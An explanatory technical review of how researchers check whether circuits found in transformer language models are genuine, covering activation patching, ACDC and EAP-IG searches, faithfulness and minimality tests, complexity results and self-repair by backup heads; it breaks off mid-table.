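# Criteria for identifying genuine circuits in neural networks

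## What a circuit is and why a search can return a false one

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs by examining its internal parts. Early researchers traced circuits by hand. Many now use automatic search, which always returns some part of the network, even when there is no compact mechanism to find. Researchers therefore need criteria that a candidate circuit should meet before anyone treats it as the mechanism behind the behaviour.

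### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks, transform the information at a single position. At the end, the network converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token has a higher probability of coming next.

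Since every component adds to the same stream, the input to any component is the sum of everything earlier components wrote. In the resulting computational graph, heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later one. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still widely studied, is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it.

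Other researchers use a finer graph, with single neurons or learned features as nodes, and the choice of graph affects what they can find. In one experiment in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used a graph that ignored token positions, so they could not distinguish two functions that the same head performed at different positions.

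### A worked example

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. One group of heads detects the repeated name, another steers attention away from it, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. Four other groups support or oppose this process. Wang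 and colleagues report that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

The main tool for such work is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses a matched prompt in which the right answer changes or disappears; Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. The patched run goes back to the clean prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. Researchers then compare the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". With invented numbers:

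| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "... John gave a drink to" | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted: "... Sally gave a drink to" | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| Patched: clean prompt, one head's output from the corrupted run | 14.0 | 12.1 | 1.9 |

Corrupting the whole prompt lowers the logit difference by 3.3 points. Corrupting only this head lowers it by 1.6, about half as much, so the head looks important. The two prompts differ by a single word so that the other information the model encodes, such as that the text is English and that a name should come next, stays the same in both runs and drops out of the comparison.

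Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a clean activation into the corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interpretation, that corrupting a component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary and restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

Patching is one form of ablation, which means replacing a component's output to see what the model does without it. The crudest replacement is zero, but later components may depend on a certain average level of input, and zero can break them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names. An average over IOI prompts would have kept part of the answer, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and the average would still have contained information about that repetition.

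### From reading weights to patching on a dataset

The idea of a circuit is older than this way of finding one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and described circuits as features joined by the network's weights. A feature is something like "a curve in this orientation". They argued that people can read the algorithm off the weights. For instance, the positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one in the same orientation form the shape of a curve. The team set weights by hand based on their understanding and got a working imitation of the original detector. They also proposed a strict test, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. They acknowledged that they did not know the role of many smaller weights.

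Work on language models took a different approach. Conmy and colleagues describe the procedure that several research groups had converged on by 2023. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a number that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then patch until they have removed everything that seems not to matter. The result is specific to those prompts, that measure and the corruption used in patching. A patching score depends on the pair of prompts being compared, unlike a weight, which is the same for every input, and this dependence is how a search can return a false circuit.

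### How two searches choose edges

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm automates the patching. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value the edge carries with the value from the corrupted run, and measures how far the output moves from the full model's. It measures this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold, τ, ACDC removes it permanently and tests the next edge on the remaining graph. Each decision therefore depends on the ones before it. Conmy and colleagues built a toy network in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tried, because the second could still produce the output, and kept the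 second.

Testing edges singly gets expensive in large models. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effects from gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) × (average slope of the loss with respect to v's input)

where the loss can be the logit difference with its sign reversed. An earlier method, EAP, took the slope at the clean input only. That can mislead, because the loss may be flat there even though swapping in the corrupted value would change the answer a great deal. EAP-IG averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts, spaced evenly from the corrupted towards the clean one; five proved enough. Suppose the edge's signal differs by 2 and the five slopes are 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and, at the clean input, 0. EAP gives the edge a score of 0, and EAP-IG gives it 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The researcher then keeps a chosen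 number of edges, either those with the largest scores regardless of sign or a set grown step by step from the scores.

Both procedures return a subgraph even when there is no circuit, so getting one is not evidence that a circuit exists. ACDC stops when it has visited every node and returns whatever is left, and a ranking of edges always has a top. The size of the result depends largely on the researcher's choice of τ or the number of edges. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes Python documentation, whose graph has 1,377 edges. They got 258 edges with τ at 0.005 and 34 with τ at 0.095. If a behaviour is spread thinly over thousands of edges, the search will return either a large subgraph or a small one that reproduces the behaviour badly, depending on the setting. Size and faithfulness (how closely the subgraph alone matches the full model) are therefore informative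 when considered together.

One way to check a search method is to run it on a network that cannot have the circuit. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained model, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated text, and then searched it for subgraphs that would bring its output close to the original model's. All the methods they tried did much better on the intact network. But two alternatives to ACDC, one that learns a mask over components and one that ranks heads by importance, also had some success on the scrambled network under some settings. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two were somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist. They did not test EAP-IG, which had not been developed yet.

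*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises this worry. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in photographs shown to the fish. The paper lists circuit discovery among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. This comparison takes little effort and is worth making because it reveals when a search finds a circuit in a network that lacks the behaviour, but it can miss a wrong path in a network that has the behaviour.

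### Incidental paths

An incidental path is a route through the graph whose measured importance comes from the particular inputs, corruption or search settings, rather than from a mechanism the model relies on for the behaviour. For example, suppose an edge active on the IOI prompts carries a signal that makes any newly mentioned name more likely to appear again. In the clean prompt, it boosts "Mary" and "John" equally, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. In the corrupted prompt, "Sally" is new, so the edge boosts "Sally" as well.

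When the researcher patches that edge into the clean run, the logits of "Mary" and "John" stay at 15.0 and 11.5, but the logit of "Sally" rises from, say, 5 to 13. Counting only these three names, the KL divergence is about 0.12. At a threshold of 0.05, which Conmy and colleagues used when searching for a pronoun circuit, ACDC would keep the edge, even though the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has not changed. It would do so only because the corrupted prompt introduced the name "Sally". If the researcher had instead corrupted the prompt by writing "Mary gave a drink to", the edge would have carried the same signal in both runs and its score would have been zero.

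The example is invented, but real circuit searches are sensitive in the same way. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) notes that in IOI, swapping the two names and altering the sentence template can make different heads appear necessary, and that which heads belong to the mechanism cannot be determined from the model's behaviour alone. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a corruption can produce spurious scores by pushing activations outside the model's normal range, and that switching from logits to probabilities can reverse the ranking of components.

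No replacement value is reliable in every case, either. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known. Patching with zeros recovered them perfectly at any threshold above zero, while patching with corrupted activations recovered them poorly. On the Python documentation task, corrupted activations worked better. At the same threshold, patching with zeros gave a subgraph of 177 edges, compared with 98 for corrupted activations, and the larger subgraph matched the model less closely.

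A badly chosen corruption can also make the search miss real parts of a circuit. In the compiled transformers, some components depended only on a token's position, which shuffling the inputs did not change. The search missed those components until Conmy and colleagues randomised the position signals as well.

### No agreed list of criteria

Researchers broadly agree that a candidate circuit needs checking, but they check for different things. Wang and colleagues asked for faithfulness, completeness (the circuit contains every part the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing superfluous). *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned a similar list into statistical tests, but replaced completeness with localisation, the degree to which the behaviour sits only in the circuit. Of the six circuits it examined, the hard-coded ones met these criteria, and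 those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. *MechRL* (2026) requires that a genuine circuit contain the components human analysts had already identified, that the behaviour collapse without the circuit, and that a random subgraph of the same size fail to perform the same function. The first condition assumes that the analysts were right. Conmy and colleagues used the same criterion but warned against that assumption.

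The requirement that a circuit stay the same when something else changes comes from several separate lines of research. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses stability across inputs to predict how well a model generalises. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that small changes in data or settings produce very different circuits, and so treats a search as a noisy measurement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited edits to the dataset used to find it. Other research examines whether circuits persist through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. On this question, Sheng and Fu cite a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues of how models keep track of entities in a text.

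*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues wrote that standards for good work in the field lack "widespread agreement". As an example of what this can lead to, they describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. It took a third study to establish that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

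## Localisability: keeping the circuit alone, then removing it

A behaviour is localisable if it depends on a small, identifiable part of the network and disappears when that part is removed. To test this, researchers ablate everything except the candidate circuit and check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. Then they ablate only the circuit, leaving the rest of the network (the circuit's complement) intact, and check whether the behaviour survives.

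Chang and Bergen (2025) explain in *Bigram Subnetworks* that the two experiments can disagree. A circuit may be necessary for a behaviour but unable to produce it alone, because it performs only one step of a longer computation. It may also be sufficient to produce the behaviour but unnecessary, because another part of the model does the same work. Many studies only ablate the circuit inside the full model, which cannot show sufficiency because the circuit may depend on something that other parts compute.

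Chang and Bergen looked for the part of a language model that predicts the next token from the current token only. They trained a mask that keeps some individual weights and sets the rest to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough. The subnetwork's losses on individual tokens correlated at 0.96 with those of plain word-pair statistics. Such subnetworks worked alone, and removing them badly damaged the full models' predictions. But the same training found subnetworks in models with random weights, though these matched the word-pair statistics less closely. A circuit can therefore score well alone partly because the search selected weights that happen to work.

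### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues put both experiments into formulas for the IOI circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference on IOI prompts when the circuit runs with everything outside it ablated. For the full model, F(M) is 3.56. Faithfulness requires a small value of

|F(M) − F(C)|

The 26-head circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. It makes up only 1.1% of all pairs of heads and token positions, with each head counted only at the position where it does its job. That share excludes the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running, so they tested the 26 heads together with every MLP block. When they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first, the model's logit difference fell to −1.1, which means that the wrong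 name had a higher logit than the right one.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running side by side, either of which is enough. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. Their completeness criterion catches the omission by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way and comparing them again. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

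|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the candidate is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the candidate, while the model still has C₂ and does the task as well as before. The gap is then large, and the candidate fails. Other researchers use the word differently: Makou and colleagues treat completeness as another name for necessity and measure it by the accuracy of the complement.

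Minimality rules out useless parts. For every part v of the circuit there should be some set K, not containing v, for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is there because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one head from C₁ changes nothing, since C₂ still does the work. Once C₂ is gone, the same head becomes indispensable.

Testing completeness exactly would mean trying every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets and whole functional groups, such as all the heads that copy names, and found only small gaps. They then searched for the worst case with a greedy procedure that draws ten heads at random, adds to K the one that widens the gap most, and repeats. It found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. One set contained two name-copying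 heads and three heads that help to detect the repeated name. Because the sets mixed functional groups like this, Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

All 26 heads passed minimality, but by very different margins. With two similar heads already removed, ablating one of the heads that detect a repeated name cut the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, more than a third of the model's total. For two of the backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, the drop was from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the total. Minimality requires only one favourable K for each head, whereas a single bad K is enough to fail completeness. Wang and colleagues had to choose K carefully for some heads, and a 1% effect found this way is weak evidence that the model needs the head.

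They also built a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, where a lower score means a closer match to the full model. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have accepted the simpler circuit. Random and grouped choices of K quickly showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

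### Three strict tests

A reader cannot tell from these scores whether a gap of 0.46 is small for a circuit of this size, or whether a 1% effect is larger than an irrelevant head would have. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues provide a basis for comparison by turning similar criteria into statistical tests on edges. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true.

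In the three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit. The circuit passes if the test does not reject it.

The equivalence test compares the circuit and the model input by input. Let Δ be the circuit's score on an input minus the model's score. If the two are equally good, each should beat the other about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

where Shi and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1. They count how often the circuit wins, and if the share is far enough outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the circuit fails. Only the winner matters, as in a sign test, and the margin does not. A circuit that trailed the model by 0.01 on every prompt would fail. One that missed by 2 points, upwards as often as downwards, would pass.

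The independence test checks whether the complement's scores are related to the model's. The null hypothesis is that the two are statistically independent, as they should be if the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Shi and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects curved relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. They then shuffle the model's scores, so that each complement score is paired with the model's score for a different input, and compute HSIC again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of them with a higher HSIC than the true pairing. If almost none are higher, the complement retains information about the task and the circuit fails the test. The test is strict, because the scores can be dependent even if the complement can't do the task. Some prompts may be harder for every part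 of the network, for example, which would lower both scores.

For minimality, Shi and colleagues ask whether removing an edge from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so they create some. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in score. They do this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others. For an edge e of the original circuit, the null hypothesis is

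P(change from removing e > change from removing an added edge) > 0.9

Rejecting the null hypothesis marks e as unnecessary. Testing many edges will produce some false alarms, so they divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges. In a circuit of 50 edges, the p-value must fall below 0.001 for an edge to be marked unnecessary. The circuit passes if the test finds no unnecessary edge. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they don't look for a set K that would make the edge matter. An edge may therefore look unnecessary if another edge in the circuit can take over its work, even though it would pass the older criterion.

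They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to transformers compiled from short programs, so their true circuits are known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. The other four circuits come from trained models:

- **IOI**, in GPT-2 small.
- **Greater-than**, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
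- **Induction**, in a two-layer model, which repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Docstring**, in a four-layer model, which supplies the next variable name in Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reversal | Pass (always ties) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
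| Compiled: proportion | Pass (always ties) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (0.07) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so there are no differences for the sign test to count, and Shi and colleagues treat the null hypothesis as true by construction. These circuits pass every test, which shows that the tests can identify a real circuit. No circuit from a trained model passes every test, and the only two that pass any come from toy transformers without MLP blocks. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but it outperforms the full model on only 24% of prompts.

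The passes also need some caution, because a test can fail to reject its null hypothesis when it has too little data. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The docstring circuit's pass is even less certain. The main results list it as minimal, but according to the paper's appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits are minimal, and fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in the main text that a few docstring edges could be removed without affecting faithfulness.

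The IOI and greater-than circuits both fail minimality. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important, and found that about 50% of the greater-than edges and 20% of the IOI edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Faithfulness did not fall steadily in the IOI circuit, because some of its heads work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues' measurements show the same effect. Their circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1, and ablating its two opposing heads raises this to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

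### Random circuits as a yardstick

A circuit can fail all the strict tests and still be far better than an arbitrary piece of the network, so Shi and colleagues added two tests that compare the candidate circuit with random ones. In each, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than a random circuit, and the candidate passes if the test rejects that hypothesis.

The sufficiency test runs the candidate circuit alone. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate has less than a 0.9 probability of being closer to the model than a random circuit is. Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits, building each one by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. To pass, the candidate has to be closer to the model than at least 96 of the 100.

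How hard the test is to pass depends on the size of the random circuits. The most common version in other work uses random circuits of the same size as the candidate. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. *MechRL* makes the same comparison in its random-subgraph condition. Passing the test shows that a circuit's score doesn't come merely from keeping enough edges, but this version is easy to pass. When 1% of a network's edges are kept at random, any given path of three edges survives with a probability of one in a million, so a random set of that size almost never contains a given mechanism.

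Shi and colleagues made the test stricter by comparing each candidate with much larger random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the edges, so their faithfulness is not due to chance. The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, though, because most random circuits of that size have probably lost something the model needs. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a 50-edge mechanism only about one time in 200.

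This suggests a sharper prediction, which Shi and colleagues also examined. If a behaviour resides in one circuit, the probability that a random circuit is as faithful as the candidate should equal the probability that it contains the candidate. They plotted both probabilities against circuit size. The induction and docstring circuits gave similar results when compared with random circuits on faithfulness, but differed in how often random circuits contained them. Shi and colleagues judged induction to be closer to the ideal.

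The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with the damage from removing a random one. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate's removal does more damage with probability at most 0.9. When Shi and colleagues drew random circuits of the same size from the candidate's complement, all four trained-model circuits passed, so their edges matter more than the edges outside them. When they drew from the whole model, so that a random circuit could include some of the candidate's own edges, the docstring circuit failed and the other three passed.

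Random circuits also help with interpreting the complement's score. Makou and colleagues expect the complement of a necessary circuit to have an accuracy close to zero, but zero is not always the right baseline. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuits behind answers to individual prompts, reports complement scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and ARC Challenge, two collections of multiple-choice questions. Random circuits score in the same range on these questions, so the complement's score need not mean that it still contains part of the mechanism.

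### When removing the whole model does less damage

Shi and colleagues tried to find out how large a random circuit has to be before removing it does more damage than removing the candidate circuit. For IOI and greater-than, they found no size large enough, because even removing the complete model did less damage than removing the candidate.

The puzzle arises because a "removed" edge in these experiments carries the value it would have had on a corrupted prompt. If the researcher removes every edge, all the values come from the corrupted prompt, so they are consistent with each other and the model gives its normal answer to that prompt. In the greater-than task, the corrupted prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, and a sensible completion of that prompt can still be a year after 1973.

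Removing only the circuit leaves the rest of the network processing the original prompt while the circuit's edges carry values from the corrupted one. This mixture may not correspond to any real text. Suppose the logit difference on an IOI prompt is 3.5. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so removing the whole model brings the difference to about 0. Removing just the circuit might bring it to −1, if the remaining parts favour the name that occurs twice. Shi and colleagues measure damage by the squared distance from the original score, which here is 12.25 for removing the whole model and 20.25 for removing just the circuit.

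They suggest that every edge in the circuit might be essential, in which case removing a random circuit that includes any of them does about as much damage as removing the circuit itself. That could explain why the damage levels off as the random circuits grow, but not why removing everything does less damage. It also fits poorly with their finding that half of the greater-than edges are dispensable.

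When Shi and colleagues set removed edges to zero instead, the anomaly disappeared. The damage from removing the candidate, relative to removing random circuits, declined steadily as the random circuits grew. They conclude that a knockout score is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with corrupted prompts, because it is sensitive to chance features of the dataset. A large score may partly reflect damage from mixing activations from two prompts. Also reporting the score for removing the whole model would at least reveal cases like these two.

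### What a claim to the smallest circuit requires

Researchers generally prefer the smaller of two equally faithful circuits, since it is easier to understand. *MechRL* compares circuit sizes only at matched faithfulness, because a larger circuit can usually score better. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be "minimal".

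The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part A outputs x₂. B and C each output x₁. D and E each output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. F always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs with XOR, so B cancels C, D cancels E, and the result is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for every pair of input values.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
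|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts: removing A breaks the circuit, though F is useless |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | A, B and C: but B and C can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | B and D |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | A |

B and D form a faithful circuit, and removing either one would make it unfaithful, but A alone does the same job with half as many components. A search that reached B and D by removing components would miss A because it would already have removed it.

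This matters for ACDC and similar methods, which go through the network only once. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass guarantees only quasi-minimality in general. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the network's size. A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores may not meet this condition, because adding the opposing heads in IOI to a circuit can move its logit difference away from the model's.

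Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a better algorithm could find the smallest circuit directly. They analysed how the time needed to answer this and other questions grows with the size of the network. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network that also makes up a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated single neurons as the parts.

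It is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the model's output on one given input. A researcher can check a proposed circuit quickly, but no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. If the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, the problem is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), and even checking a proposed circuit is hard because the check covers all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset so often fail outside it.

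The obvious ways around the problem do not help much. It stays hard in networks with few layers, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, under any of the five standard kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Counting the circuits that would do is also intractable. So are several questions about removal and patching:

- finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the model's output;
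- finding a small set whose activations, patched from another input, bring about that input's answer;
- finding a small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, which is the strictest form of necessity.

Testing for redundancy is somewhat easier. Adolfi and colleagues considered whether the model's output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set. Checking this is intractable in general but feasible when the chosen set is small, even in a large network. Completeness tests have a similar limit, because a researcher can try every subset of a circuit condensed to a handful of parts but not every subset of 26 heads.

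Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, on the other hand, is easy for a given input. If neurons are removed one by one in a fixed order, the output must break at some step, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not. Binary search finds such a step in about ten tests for a thousand neurons. The neurons present just before the break form a faithful circuit, which fails without the neuron removed at that step. The circuit may still include many other neurons that it doesn't need.

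Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits with some indispensable parts and many dispensable ones. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it can return a circuit of this kind. The greater-than circuit fits the description, since half of its edges could be removed.

These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, though trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also prove that the single-input versions of several problems can be translated into satisfiability problems, which existing software often handles well in practice. No such translation is known for the version that covers all inputs.

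For small networks, Hadad and colleagues find a lower bound on circuit size using blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal makes faithfulness impossible. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. For example, if P alone is a blocking set, and Q and R together form another, then a faithful circuit needs P and at least one of Q and R, so it has at least two parts. The size of the smallest selection that includes a part from every known blocking set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If that selection is itself faithful, no faithful circuit is smaller. This requires a monotonic test of faithfulness, which Hadad and colleagues obtain by requiring the circuit to match the model over whole ranges of inputs and replacement values.

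The experiments used small image classifiers, and the search for blocking sets was limited to sets of up to three parts. Some circuits found by greedy removal matched the lower bound exactly, which proves that no smaller circuit would work. The method depends on software that verifies a network's behaviour over a continuous range of inputs, and such software does not yet scale to the largest models. Someone who runs ACDC on a language model can report that the search found no smaller circuit at that threshold, but would also need a lower bound to show that none exists.

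## Why removing a circuit can mislead

A removal test measures how a network behaves without a circuit, which does not always show what the circuit does in the intact network. Other parts may take over the lost function, or may already have been performing it too, so a real mechanism can look unnecessary.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while tracing the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Three heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. To check for other heads that do the same job, the team ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. The team called the eight with the most direct influence on the output after the ablation backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally,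 and two mostly copy the repeated name. Anyone relying on removal alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they are the main source of the answer in a normal run.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation was caused by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

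Their analysis distinguishes two effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far the logit moves when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

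If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In the Chinchilla model, self-repair made up for about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where it was strongest. Some of this came from later attention layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token and lowered it less after the ablation.

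The MLP blocks' response differs from a backup. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later block, reacting to that head, subtracts 0.7. The head's net contribution is 0.3, which ablation measures correctly and the direct effect overstates. Such corrections are common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when that layer wrote more. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern probably does not explain the IOI backup heads.

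Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's own effect, so the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair came from LayerNorm rather than from another head or neuron. Just before computing the logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor shrinks too, which scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct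 effect on average. They recommend holding the divisor fixed during ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream the most.

Self-repair may be only a modest problem for circuit searches. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest. However, a search may still misclassify borderline components, and repair can be almost total, as with the name movers.

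The word "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup heads copying names in the intact model on more general text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began to copy names on IOI prompts as well. One possible explanation is that several heads can copy the name, and the first to do so removes the signal that triggers the others. If so, the backup heads are part of the same mechanism even on prompts where they do nothing, and a complete circuit should include them.

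### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A backup head becomes active only when another head fails, but two routes can also carry the same signal at the same time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies how edges combine at the node that receives them. In its toy transformer example, two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a single node. An AND gate needs both heads, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions, which are 1 from A₁ and 1.5 from A₂.

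| Active heads | AND output | OR output | ADDER output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
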